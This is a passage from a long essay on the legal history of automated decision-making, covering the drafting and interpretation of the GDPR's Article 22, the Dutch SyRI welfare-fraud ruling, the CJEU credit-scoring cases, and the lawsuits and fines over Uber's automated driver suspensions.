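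The timing makes it hard to believe that the leaks had no effect, but the evidence is weaker on how much they changed the text. Rossi's search terms picked up any article on internet privacy, including stories about spying unrelated to the regulation, which does not cover intelligence services. Quiet politics also does not explain why the Commission's proposal favoured privacy groups in January 2012, when hardly anyone was paying attention. A large majority at first reading may not mean much, because the Council still had to agree and MEPs could vote for strict rules knowing that governments would probably soften them.

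Moulonguet's interviews with MEPs, their assistants, officials and an industry representative support the same conclusion. Six of the nine interviewees mentioned Snowden without prompting, and Moulonguet concludes from two interviews that the leaks pushed hesitant groups to support the report. But the report was already well advanced by June 2013, and the only provision anyone could attribute to the leaks restricted the transfer of data to foreign authorities. Moulonguet gives more weight to Albrecht, the LIBE committee and Parliament's long record of defending data protection. People who worked on a law may well overrate their own part in it, but the industry representative also thought Albrecht had mattered.

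### Why the strict version did not survive

Rossi's study stops at Parliament's vote, but Hildén's continues to 2016, when Parliament gave its final approval on 14 April, as Pohle recounts in *Deconstructing a verbal sparring match*. Hildén compared all the versions and found that where the Council and Parliament had proposed different changes, the Council's were usually adopted. Public anger over surveillance did little to change the Council's position, which was mostly closer to what business wanted. Ministers negotiated largely in private, and national companies could lobby them at home.

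The final regulation contains many concessions to companies. It generally requires "unambiguous" consent, although the Commission and Parliament had wanted explicit consent. The Commission's draft let NGOs complain to a regulator on their own initiative, but the final text requires a mandate from the person affected unless national law allows complaints without one. The regulation also takes a "risk-based approach", under which several duties apply only to high-risk uses of data. AmCham and the Centre for Information Policy Leadership had both lobbied for this approach.

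But business did not get everything. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, and companies must build in privacy by default. Multinationals had also wanted one set of rules for the whole EU but got a long list of national exceptions. Governments wanted many of those exceptions to protect their own uses of data. Hildén found a close resemblance between the texts and what lobbyists asked for, which does not prove that lobbying was the cause. Kreiken admits the same about the Dutch letters, since officials may have settled on a position before the letters arrived.

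The two accounts fit together fairly well for the GDPR as a whole. The leaks helped the regulation through Parliament with its main protections intact, and the Council then removed some of them. Hildén's account fits the profiling rule much better, because the final article contains none of Parliament's most distinctive demands, which were the ban on predominantly automated decisions, the compulsory human assessment and the duty to explain.

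The clause on foreign authorities responded directly to the NSA scandal, and it survived the trilogue as Article 48. By contrast, governments could drop the strict profiling provisions without appearing to give in to American intelligence agencies, because the newspapers had focused on the NSA rather than on credit scores. This comparison covers only one pair of clauses, but it suggests that a scandal mainly protects the provisions that voters can connect to it.

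Public attention did not protect every relevant safeguard, even in Parliament. In March 2014, nine months after the first leaks, MEPs passed a text that deleted the Commission's rule that consent does not count where there is a clear imbalance between the parties. AmCham, Insurance Europe and Eurofinas, the consumer lenders' association, had all asked for the deletion. The Council put the principle back only in a recital. The weaker protection mattered for automated decisions because consent was now one of the three ways to justify them.

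Business did not control the wording of the profiling rule, though. The final text left out "severely affects" and the loophole for pseudonymous data, and it gave insurers no exemption of their own. The result is closer to the 1995 rule with firmer safeguards. A rule of this kind would probably have survived without Snowden's disclosures, because Reding had already made the 1995 Directive her minimum.

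Because the trilogue was closed, it is not clear who gave up Parliament's version or what they got in return. Governments seem most likely to have pressed for its removal, since a compulsory human assessment would have applied to their own tax and benefit offices as well as to banks. Hildén notes that the Council's draft had ensured that public authorities could use profiling on sensitive data. The final text also lets governments authorise automated decisions by law, and it drops the requirement in both earlier versions that the authorisation be express.

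## 2016 to 2018: the dispute over what Article 22 means

After the EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016, the dispute shifted from its wording to its meaning. The final text was vague in places, and academics and data protection authorities spent the two years before the regulation applied arguing for readings that would restore part of what Parliament had lost.

### How the claim of a right to explanation spread

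The argument over explanations started with a short paper for computer scientists, *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, in which Goodman and Flaxman (2016) wrote that the GDPR would "effectively create" a right for people to ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them.

They had a practical reason to want one. Recital 71 asks companies to prevent profiling from discriminating on the basis of sensitive data such as ethnicity. If the recital covers only the sensitive data itself, a lender can delete the ethnicity column and still discriminate by postcode. If it covers everything that correlates with ethnicity, the lender may have to delete so much data that its model becomes useless.

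Goodman and Flaxman also simulated a bias that deleting data would not fix. They generated datasets of 500 people in which everyone, white or not, had a 95% chance of repaying a loan. The simulated lender approved an applicant only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for their chance of repayment was above 90%. That interval is wider for groups with fewer examples in the data. When non-white people made up less than 30% of the population, the lender refused all of them and approved all the white applicants. Someone refused this way would be unlikely to guess the reason without an explanation of how the model worked.

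The legal part of the paper was brief. According to *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (Selbst and Powles, 2017), the first version relied on the non-binding recital 71, and the revised version relied on the duty in Articles 13 and 14 to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The claim still spread quickly. Wachter and colleagues list the British data protection authority, a House of Commons committee and *Wired* among those who had repeated it by the end of 2016. The Center for Data Innovation, which called the right a harmful restriction on AI, also assumed it existed.

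### The three possible sources of the right

Wachter and colleagues looked for the right in Article 22, in Articles 13 and 14, and in Article 15, and rejected each.

Article 22(3) lists almost the same safeguards as recital 71, but only the recital includes a right to an explanation. The CJEU had already held that a recital can help to interpret a rule but "cannot in itself constitute such a rule". The omission also looked deliberate, because the Council's draft of December 2014 had moved the duty to explain, which Parliament had proposed, from the article to a recital. Wachter and colleagues added that it would be unfair to fine companies for breaching a duty that the law had never clearly imposed.

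Selbst and Powles agreed that Article 22 alone does not create a right to explanation. They thought the drafting history proved little, because negotiators reject many proposals and may have believed other articles already covered explanations. That is possible, but the right was moved from an article to a recital, which favours Wachter and colleagues on this point.

A company must give notice under Article 13 when it collects data from a person, and within about a month under Article 14 if it got the data from somebody else. Wachter and colleagues argued that the notice can describe only the system, because no decision has been made yet.

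Selbst and Powles replied that most trained models are deterministic, meaning that the same data always produces the same result. Anyone who can fully explain the model can therefore explain what it will do with a particular applicant's data, which the company has by then. This is true of a complete explanation, but neither side thought the GDPR required one. A bank could truthfully say that it considers income and payment history without telling the woman refused a €5,000 loan why it turned her down. Selbst and Powles would not consider that notice "meaningful".

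**Article 15** lets people ask for access to their data at any time, including after a decision, so the problem of timing disappears. Wachter and colleagues relied instead on its wording, which is identical to that of Articles 13 and 14 and refers to "envisaged" consequences, as if the decision were still to come. They also pointed to practice under the 1995 Directive, including a 2014 ruling in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice let SCHUFA keep its formula and the weights of its factors secret. German law also gave people a separate right to the main reasons for an automated refusal, which would have been unnecessary if the right of access already covered them.

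Selbst and Powles objected that this argument carried a time limit over to Article 15, which does not contain one. The German cases interpreted a law that the GDPR was about to replace. The Directive had promised only "knowledge of the logic involved", whereas the GDPR added the word "meaningful" and a right to contest the decision. Selbst and Powles proposed that the information should let someone without technical training use her rights, for instance by judging whether she has a discrimination claim. They left the form of the explanation open so that the rule would not exclude neural networks that companies can explain in other ways.

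The disagreement was partly about tactics. Wachter and colleagues, who were not against explanations, warned that the GDPR could turn out "toothless" and recommended changes to the law. Selbst and Powles thought publicly denying that the right existed would help companies, and expected the defendant in the first court case to cite the title of Wachter's paper. Whenever a legal text is vague, campaigners face the same choice between stressing its weakness to get it amended and stressing its strength to persuade a court.

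The second approach did better here. Nobody amended Article 22, and in 2025 the CJEU found the right to an explanation in Article 15, almost seven years after the GDPR began to apply. As late as 2019, Castets-Renard wrote in *Accountability of Algorithms in the GDPR and Beyond* that it was too early to say the right existed even implicitly. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) offered a way around the dispute. It accepted that there was no binding right but proposed telling applicants what would have changed the outcome, which does not require explaining the model's internal logic. The CJEU has since said that such an explanation may be enough.

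### The regulators' guidelines

The Article 29 Working Party published draft guidelines in October 2017 and the final version in February 2018. The guidelines were not binding, but companies had reason to follow them because the authorities that wrote them would soon be able to impose much larger fines.

The guidelines' most important statement was that Article 22(1) is a general prohibition. This was not obvious from the GDPR's wording, which refers to a "right". On the same day as the GDPR, the EU adopted a directive on data in criminal justice that explicitly required member states to provide for solely automated decisions "to be prohibited". Legislators could therefore have written a ban into the GDPR in the same way.

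The best argument for reading Article 22 as a ban comes from its structure. It lists the cases in which automated decisions are allowed and the safeguards that must then apply, which would make little sense if such decisions were lawful until someone objected. Djeffal adds that companies run a much lower risk if enforcement depends on individuals, and some may be tempted to break the law and hope that nobody complains. Regulators also read the article as a ban, and *The Explainability of Automated Decision-Making* (Cotogni, 2024) notes that the CJEU confirmed their reading in 2023. That reading undid much of the damage done in the 1990s by the change from a ban to a right.

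The Working Party also tried to close the loophole for token human involvement. Wachter and colleagues had warned that even a nominal human role might take a decision outside the rule. In the German case of 2014, for example, the court found no automated decision because the software had only prepared the evidence and a person had formally decided.

The Working Party's draft standard required the reviewer to consider "all the available input and output data", but after the consultation the final version said "all the relevant data". The new wording is more workable for a model with thousands of inputs, but it lets companies argue about what is relevant. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership was among those who commented, though it is unclear whose comments led to the change.

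The guidelines did not restore Parliament's proposed ban on "predominantly" automated decisions. If a clerk reviews a case conscientiously but gives an automated score most of the weight, the decision still counts as a human one.

The draft partly supported both sides of the dispute over explanations. Like Wachter and colleagues, the Working Party wrote that Article 15 implied "a more general form of oversight", not a right to have a particular decision explained. But it wrote that people can challenge a decision only if they "fully understand how it has been made and on what basis". The final version asked companies to find simple ways to tell people the rationale or the criteria behind a decision, without necessarily disclosing the algorithm. Companies could not use trade secrets as an excuse for refusing to give any information.

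### Do explanations and human reviewers help?

Some academics doubted that these rights would do much for the people affected, even on the most generous reading. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, argued that individual rights in privacy law have "unreasonably burdened the average data subject". A refused borrower has to realise that software made the decision, request an explanation, understand it and then complain. Even then, an explanation of her own case will not show whether the bank treats a whole group worse, and Castets-Renard notes that she has no means of proving it.

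In an earlier paper, *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Edwards and Veale had looked for remedies elsewhere in the GDPR. They favoured duties on companies, such as designing systems for privacy, assessing their impact in advance and having them certified. They also saw promise in the rights to erase data and to transfer it to another company, although these are also individual rights and carry the same burden.

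The guidelines partly address this objection. If Article 22 is a prohibition, a regulator can act against a bank without waiting for a customer to invoke it. The Working Party also recommended, but did not require, algorithmic auditing (testing systems to show that they work as intended and do not produce discriminatory or unjustified results). *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) classes auditing as a task for designers, programmers and certifiers, so the borrower does not have to do anything.

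A more basic question is whether human review improves decisions. The European Commission warned in 1992 that software's results look objective and that a human decision-maker "may attach too much weight" to them. Ben Green later reviewed the evidence and found that reviewers often do defer to the software, and that when they override it, they often do so badly.

Castets-Renard gives two reasons why a reviewer might defer to the software. A clerk who departs from its suggestion has to justify doing so, and if the model is opaque or comes from an outside supplier, the clerk may have little to examine. The software may also be less biased than the clerk. Credit scores, for example, are based on payment records, while a clerk may be prejudiced.

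The Working Party's standard covers the clerk's powers, skills and information, so it should help with the second of these reasons. It does less about the first, because a clerk with full authority can still agree with the score every time. A regulator could check how often reviewers change the result, but a low figure might mean either that they are rubber-stamping the software or that the software is usually right.

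Human review is therefore a weaker safeguard than campaigners for it have tended to assume. It can still correct mistakes the software cannot detect, such as assigning someone a debt that belongs to another person with the same name. It is much less likely to correct bias in the model, which audits are better suited to address.

### France goes further

Article 22 lets governments authorise automated decisions by law, and France did so in an unusual way. It had already gone beyond the GDPR in one respect. The Digital Republic Act of October 2016 requires public bodies to tell people when they have used an algorithm to reach a decision about them. Anyone affected can ask for the algorithm's rules and the main features of how the public body applied them. Lanna (2026), in *France*, also lists duties to publish general information about such algorithms and disclose their source code.

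These duties apply to decisions taken "on the basis of" an algorithm, and the word "solely" does not appear. So a welfare office might avoid Article 22 just by having an official sign the letter, but it cannot avoid these duties that way.

France's data protection law of June 2018 allowed public bodies to make fully automated decisions, which French law had previously forbidden. Under the law's new conditions, they may not use sensitive data, and they must be able to explain in detail, in a form the person can understand, how the algorithm treated the case.

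The Constitutional Council reviewed the law before it took effect and strengthened these conditions. It ruled that a public body may not base a decision solely on an algorithm if it cannot disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, or if the algorithm can change its own rules without the body's control and approval. In either case, a person must make the decision. Under the GDPR, by contrast, regulators and courts weigh trade secrets case by case.

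French companies face looser rules. They must provide the rules and main characteristics of their systems on request, but they can withhold legally protected secrets. The stricter rules for public bodies may also burden the state relatively little, because these bodies design most of their algorithms themselves, including those for family allowances and university places, and so have few suppliers' secrets to protect. Police and security software is more likely to come from private companies.

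Other governments used their freedom differently. Germany's 2017 law gave insurers an exception that was not in the GDPR, for some decisions under insurance contracts, including those that grant the customer's request in full. Britain's 2018 law required organisations to notify people in writing of automated decisions authorised by law, and to reconsider them on request.

Castets-Renard doubted that the French rules would be well enforced. The CNIL and the consumer protection authority shared responsibility for access to the rules behind automated systems, and she thought neither had enough powers or staff to oversee algorithms effectively.

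## 2014 to 2026: European court cases and complaints

Campaigners, unions and individual customers started most of the disputes that settled what European rules on automated decisions require in practice. Some sued governments, while others complained to data protection authorities about companies, or went to court when an authority rejected their complaints. The best-known case against a government was about a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud.

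### How SyRI worked

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) linked records from different public bodies to identify people who might be cheating the benefit or tax system. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the judgment that ended SyRI, describes its origins. In 2005 officials began comparing water consumption with the declared living arrangements of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. The Dutch data protection authority criticised the project, and investigators responded by building a closed environment for matching files, which they called the "black box". Between 2008 and 2014 joint teams from several agencies ran 160 anti-fraud projects, 22 of which used SyRI or a forerunner.

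A law in force from January 2014 gave the practice a legal basis. The data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on legislation, had objected that it was too broad. Hendrickx and Wisman, who both worked on the lawsuit that followed, report in *The SyRI Victory* (2020) that no politician voted against the law.

A SyRI project started when two or more bodies, such as a municipality and the tax administration, asked the social affairs minister to run one. A public data-processing agency linked their files, replaced the names with codes and compared the result with a risk model. The model gave points for each warning sign, more for rarer ones, and anyone who scored above a fixed threshold became a potential hit. The government's examples included benefit recipients who register at different addresses but live together, and someone with several garages in one neighbourhood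 who registers several vehicles within a short time.

Analysts at a government inspectorate then reviewed the hits under the real names and removed false positives. The minister issued a "risk report" for each remaining person, meaning that the person deserved investigation. The report could stay in a register for two years, and the police and prosecutors could ask to see it. Nobody had to tell the person about it. The law listed 17 categories of usable data, and the court found it hard to imagine any personal data that fell outside them.

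The government started five SyRI projects after 2015 and used the system only in districts it considered problem areas. SyRI flagged 1,263 of the 12,000 addresses it examined in two Rotterdam neighbourhoods, according to the news site The Correspondent.

### The coalition against it

From 2014 the Platform for the Protection of Civil Rights, a Dutch network of groups worried about privacy, discussed SyRI at its monthly meetings. Its chair, Tijmen Wisman, was writing a doctorate in law. Jelle Klaas, a human rights lawyer, was looking for suitable cases and attended one of the meetings. He concluded that a lawsuit was the right tool because the law had already passed and it was too late to lobby. *Algorithmic Governance, the Dutch Childcare Allowance Scandal* (Blokker, 2026) reports that the coalition formed in 2016 and filed a freedom of information request in 2017. The coalition sued the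 State in March 2018.

The organisers chose the claimants carefully. Dutch law allows an organisation to sue in the public interest if its statutes give it that purpose. The Platform qualified, as did the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists (NJCM) and the campaign group Privacy First. A foundation for psychotherapy patients could argue that SyRI might affect its members in particular. The National Client Participation Council, which represents people who receive benefits, also joined. So did two well-known writers, Maxim Februari and Tommy Wieringa, whom the organisers wanted mainly for the attention they would attract.

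SyRI was abstract to the public, and the writers helped make it concrete. When a talk show guest suggested that the system might uncover drug laboratories, Wieringa asked when the guest had last been tested for a sexually transmitted disease and what the result was. The campaign's name was "Suspect until Proven Otherwise", and Wisman's colleagues joked that they should be able to explain the problem to their mothers-in-law.

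The publicity brought in FNV, the largest Dutch trade union federation, in July 2018. Hendrickx and Wisman credit the union with helping in two ways. Its joining gave the claimants another round of written argument, which they used to develop the point about automated decisions under the GDPR. It also had active members in Rotterdam, whereas the privacy groups had no contact with the people SyRI had scanned. The union distributed leaflets and held a meeting with about 80 residents, some of whom later lobbied the mayor. He ended the use of SyRI in the city in July 2019, seven months before the court ruled.

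Philip Alston, the UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, warned in a brief to the court that such systems threatened the rights of the poorest. Dutch courts rarely receive briefs from outsiders, and this one made the national news. The judges relied on his views only in passing, when they summarised the argument about discrimination.

### The ruling of February 2020

On 5 February 2020 the court held that the SyRI legislation breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The judges agreed with the government that fraud was a serious problem, that the State could use new technology against it, and that the law did not allow officials to collect data at random.

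The government lost because of its secrecy. It said SyRI was a simple decision tree that compared existing facts and did not learn by itself, but it refused to disclose the risk model or the warning signs, arguing that people would adjust their behaviour. The court assumed that the government was not using self-learning software at the time, but found that the law allowed it and that nobody outside could check how the model worked. The court therefore could not rule out that SyRI linked people to fraud because they were poor or had a migrant background. Someone with a risk report against them would also struggle to contest it. Each participating agency also judged whether its own data were necessary, and no independent body reviewed a project as a whole before it began.

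The union's lawyers argued that the risk report was itself an automated decision under Article 22, because weeding out false positives did not amount to meaningful human intervention. The court, citing the Working Party's guidelines, agreed that a report had a significant effect on a person's private life, even though officials could not base a sanction on it alone. But it did not decide whether the report met the rest of the definition or fell under an exception, because it could apply Article 8 without doing so.

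That made Article 8 the more useful provision here. A government facing an Article 22 claim can point to the official at the end of the process, and a dispute about that official's role may take up the whole case. Under Article 8, the claimants only had to show an interference with private life, which the State conceded and then had to justify. But the court weighed this particular law, so a government can try again with better safeguards.

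The court dismissed most of the individual claims, although Hendrickx and Wisman called the result a landslide. It refused to order the government to disclose the risk models of two projects or to destroy the data it had gathered. It also left in force the general provision that lets agencies share data to fight fraud. The court ruled out the clients' council as a claimant because it had no legal personality, and the two writers because they could not show that SyRI had processed their data. This was nearly impossible to show because the government did not tell people when it used their data, the same secrecy that led the court to rule for the organisations.

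### What changed after SyRI

In April 2020 the government decided not to appeal, and the ruling became final, but the state secretary responsible said she intended to keep exploring risk models in social security. According to Hendrickx and Wisman, the employment agency began reviewing its own fraud systems and many municipal councils questioned theirs. The tax service shut down one system, but it was also under investigation by the data protection authority, so the ruling may not have been the main reason.

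Outside observers were more cautious. IAPP's *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, a summary of a scholarly article for privacy professionals, judged the immediate effects limited because a court might approve a similar but more transparent system. Voeten's *SyRI*, a master's thesis based on interviews with the campaigners, found that they had won in court without changing how the government thought about such systems, partly because few politicians want to oppose something presented as a way to catch fraudsters.

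The next data-sharing law supports the cautious view. Campaigners called it "Super SyRI", and the lower house approved it in December 2020, ten months after the ruling. It took effect on 1 March 2025 and allows four existing partnerships to process data together, including against organised crime and money laundering (Government of the Netherlands, *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act*, 2024). The FNV and the clients' council opposed it. People are notified when the organisations exchange their data, according to the Dutch technology magazine Computable. The SyRI law did not require this. The court's criticism may well have had some influence on the change, but the pooling of data has continued.

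SyRI was not involved in the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authorities reclaimed large sums from more than 35,000 parents and which led the cabinet to resign in January 2021. Blokker treats the scandal as an application of SyRI, but the judgment lists only neighbourhood projects since 2015. The tax authorities selected the parents using separate software, so the lawsuit deserves neither credit nor blame for what happened to them.

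### The British visa tool

In Britain, campaigners got a system withdrawn without a judgment. The Home Office, the interior ministry, used a "streaming tool" that sorted visa applicants into red, amber and green groups. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, and the legal non-profit Foxglove first had to find out how the tool worked. This took a long time, according to Digital Freedom Fund (2020), which supports such lawsuits. They learned that the tool took nationality into account and appeared to put some nationalities straight into the high-risk red group. Applicants rated red faced more scrutiny, and JCWI argued that this made refusal more likely, HuffPost UK reported.

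JCWI went to court over the Home Office's visa algorithm in June 2020 (Trendall, *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*, 2020). It argued that the tool was discriminatory under the Equality Act 2010 and irrational under common law (UK Human Rights Blog, *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review*, 2020). Neither ground depends on whether an official signs the final decision. On 3 August the government's lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process. It stopped on 7 August, before any hearing (Foxglove, *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm*).

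The case took about two months from filing to withdrawal. But the Home Office denied that the tool was racially discriminatory, and no judge ruled on the question. The next claimant against a similar tool would have no precedent to cite, which may be one reason governments give up cases like this early.

### Credit scores at the Court of Justice

The leading rulings on automated decisions by companies came from cases brought by two customers the companies had turned down. OQ, the borrower in the SCHUFA case, also wanted the credit bureau to delete entries she thought were wrong. She complained to Hesse's data protection authority in 2018, and when it rejected her complaint in 2020, she sued it in the Wiesbaden administrative court.

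That court referred the case (C-634/21) to the CJEU, which ruled in December 2023 that the score itself is a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. On the same day, in related cases about SCHUFA's records of discharged debts, the CJEU held that national courts must fully review a regulator's decision on a complaint. This second ruling has received less attention, but it matters to people who complain to regulators because they can now challenge the substance of a refusal in court.

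The ruling did not ban credit scores, and a lender can still argue that the score was only one factor among several. A national court then has to work out how much weight the score carried, which is difficult without the lender's internal records. The CJEU also left open whether German law authorised scoring. The German government proposed a new provision in February 2024, but parliament had not passed it when the governing coalition collapsed that November.

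The second customer, in case C-203/22, was the woman whom an Austrian phone company had refused a contract because of an automated credit check by the bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Austrian data protection authority took her side, and a federal court held in a final decision that the bureau had not given her enough information about the logic involved. She then asked the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, to make the bureau comply. The city refused because it thought the bureau had done enough, so she still did not have the information the court had found lacking.

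The Vienna administrative court therefore asked the CJEU what an explanation must contain. In February 2025, the CJEU recognised the right to an explanation. It also ruled that a state may not decide the outcome in advance, as an Austrian law did by generally excluding access that would endanger a trade secret. Companies could no longer use trade secrecy as a blanket defence.

Regulators can now enforce the duty with some confidence. Seven months after the ruling, Hamburg's regulator fined a company that had automatically rejected credit card applications from several customers with good credit records. The company had not properly explained the refusals when the customers asked.

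Two individuals with ordinary grievances, not digital rights campaigns, brought the cases that led to these rulings. The coalition that won the SyRI case had also argued Article 22, but the court did not decide the point. The difference is partly procedural, because each individual had a specific refusal and a specific score to put before a judge, and the SyRI claimants did not.

### noyb and the use of complaints

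Under Article 80 of the GDPR, a person can authorise a non-profit organisation to complain or sue on their behalf. The digital rights group noyb relies on this right. It finds someone whose experience is typical of millions of users, drafts the complaint, chooses a suitable regulator and goes to court if the regulator stalls. On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, it filed four complaints in four countries against Google, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, arguing that they forced users to consent to the use of their data.

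The results show how much the choice of regulator matters. The French CNIL, acting on complaints from noyb and La Quadrature du Net, fined Google €50 million in January 2019. The Irish regulator handled the complaints against Facebook and Instagram because their owner, Meta, has its European headquarters in Dublin. It fined Meta €390 million in January 2023, after other European authorities had overruled its more lenient draft decision.

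These complaints concerned consent, not automated decisions, but the method suits Article 22 because filing a complaint is free and the regulator can demand documents that a refused customer would never see. The largest fine for automated decisions came from a complaint of the same type.

### Drivers against Uber and Ola

Ride-hailing companies use software to allocate trips, set fares and look for fraud, and this software can end a driver's income overnight. Worker Info Exchange, a British group founded by the former Uber driver James Farrar, helps drivers request their data under Article 15 of the GDPR. The requests are a way to collect evidence, since a driver who does not know how the company blocked his account cannot easily argue that software did it.

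In 2020 drivers backed by Worker Info Exchange and a British drivers' union sued Uber and its rival Ola in Amsterdam. Their lawyer, Anton Ekker, had also represented the SyRI claimants. In an online question session, *Hi, I’m Anton Ekker and I won the first case*, he said that Uber's software resembled SyRI but was much more intrusive because of the amount of data and the consequences for drivers.

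The district court largely accepted Uber's account in March 2021, including its claim that employees reviewed suspected fraud before blocking anyone. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed much of this. It found that the human role in some deactivations was little more than symbolic, and noted that the drivers had been given no chance to be heard. It ordered Uber to explain how its software matched drivers with passengers and set fares, and ordered Ola to explain scores such as its estimate of the probability that a driver was committing fraud. The court did not accept trade secrecy as an excuse for either company. The case was an early court test of the Working Party's recommended standard for human involvement, and the drivers won on that point because Uber had to show what its reviewers did.

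In October 2023 the district court held that Uber owed €584,000 in penalty payments because it still had not given enough information about automated deactivations. The orders benefited only the drivers who had sued, and any other driver who wanted an explanation had to ask for one.

### The €825 million fine

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a human rights organisation, filed a collective complaint on behalf of more than 170 French Uber drivers with the CNIL, France's data protection authority. It added to the complaint in 2021, according to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European office leads cross-border cases. Uber's is in Amsterdam, so the CNIL passed the case to the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP).

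The AP fined Uber €824,990,000 in a decision that Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* dates to 17 August 2026. The European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Working Party, summarizes the findings in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. According to the summary, there were 171 complainants. Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers who were flagged for suspected fraud or whose ratings from passengers were too low, and permanently blocked those whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were closed. The AP found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about those decisions.

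The €825 million fine on Uber is the second largest under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023 over data transfers (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*). The German fines for unexplained credit refusals were less than a thousandth the size of the Uber fine. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, calculates that the Uber fine equals about 72% of the total value of GDPR fines in the European Economic Area in 2025.

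Uber says that the regulator examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" (ABC News, *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts*, 2026). It also calls the fine disproportionate and says that people now review its decisions, drivers can contest suspensions, and it no longer closes accounts permanently through software alone. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, Uber has stopped the violations. Uber has appealed, and as of 8 October 2026 no court had given a final decision.

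The fine came six years after the drivers first complained. The AP's findings cover 2018 to 2022, so the fine also came eight years after the earliest conduct and about four years after the latest. The AP dealt with the drivers' main grievance last, after fining Uber for other breaches. It imposed a €10 million fine in early 2024, partly because Uber made it needlessly hard for drivers to see their data, according to Digital Watch's *Dutch DPA fines Uber €10 million for privacy violations*. A €290 million fine later that year, for sending drivers' data to the United States, came out of the same French complaints.

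### The routes compared

| Route | Time to a result | What the claimants needed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-interest lawsuit (SyRI) | Under two years from the summons | A law that interfered with privacy, and organisations entitled to sue | The government abandoned the system and later passed another data-sharing law |
| Judicial review (visa tool) | Two months from filing | Evidence of how the tool treated nationalities | The Home Office withdrew the tool, and no court ruled |
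| Complaint, then a lawsuit against the regulator (SCHUFA) | About five years | One refusal and one score | An interpretation that binds courts across the EU |
| Access requests and lawsuits (Uber and Ola) | Nearly three years | Blocked accounts and the answers to data requests | The companies had to explain decisions to the drivers who sued |
| Collective complaint (Uber) | About six years, with an appeal pending | 171 drivers and an organisation to represent them | A fine of €825 million |

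These times exclude preparation, which often took the longest. The Dutch groups had been discussing SyRI for four years when they sued, and JCWI and Foxglove needed months of correspondence to learn what to challenge.

Court fees for suing were low, but preparing a case took a lot of work. In the SyRI case the State had to pay the winners €3,250.51, of which €1,900.50 was for their lawyers, under a fixed tariff. Four members of the Platform had sifted through documents for the case, often late at night, and the Digital Freedom Fund provided money. The fixed tariff should also protect a group that loses against the State from a ruinous bill. A complaint costs the complainant almost nothing because the regulator investigates, but the complainant does not control the pace or which breaches the regulator pursues first.

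The routes also differ in what claimants have to prove. The SyRI claimants won without ever seeing the risk model, mainly because the government refused to disclose it. That would be harder to repeat against a company, because Article 8 mainly binds governments. The drivers had to prove that software had made the decision, and they could get the records only through access requests, a court order or a regulator's investigation.

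It is less clear which route changes behaviour. Use of the British tool and SyRI stopped because of litigation, or at least very soon after it. Uber had ended the practices by 2022, before the Amsterdam appeal ruling and the fine. The lawsuits and the French complaint were under way by then and may have pushed Uber to act, but it may also have had commercial reasons, such as keeping drivers. The fine matters more as a warning to other companies, and its effect will depend on the appeal against it.

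Drivers have gained less from it directly, because the money goes to the state. A French driver whose account the software closed in 2018 would have to bring a separate damages claim to recover lost earnings.

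## 2008 to 2020: American lawsuits, civil rights groups and city laws

Americans could not use most of these European routes because Congress has never passed a comprehensive privacy law. Ozer describes a patchwork of federal laws for single sectors, such as health, and state laws that mostly rely on notice and consent. Campaigners therefore had to use laws written for other purposes or persuade a city or state to pass new ones.

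Their main argument against public bodies was due process. The Fourteenth Amendment to the US constitution forbids states to take away life, liberty or property without it, and courts count a benefit that someone already receives as property. Judges decide how much process a person is owed by weighing what the person could lose, the risk of a mistake, the value of extra safeguards and the cost to the government. The law professor Danielle Citron applied this reasoning to software in *Technological Due Process* (2008). IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* sums up her idea as a right to understand automated systems and to have meaningful ways to challenge them.

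### Care budgets in Idaho and Arkansas

Idaho's Medicaid programme, public health insurance for people on low incomes, pays for disabled adults to live at home instead of in institutions. In 2011 the state notified many of them of lower budgets. Courthouse News reported that the benchmark budget had fallen from $54,965 to $24,476.

*K.W. v. Armstrong*, a 2016 decision of the U.S. District Court for Idaho, describes how the software worked. An assessor visited each person and ticked boxes for needs such as help with feeding or using the toilet. The software started from a fixed sum and adjusted it for each answer. In one woman's case it began with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and continued through her other needs. Her notice showed the boxes and the total but did not explain why her budget had fallen.

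Sixteen people sued on behalf of about 3,600 participants. Their lawyers included the ACLU of Idaho, a civil liberties group. The plaintiffs first challenged the notices, and the court rejected three versions. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults*, the court also extended an order against the cuts to everyone in the programme.

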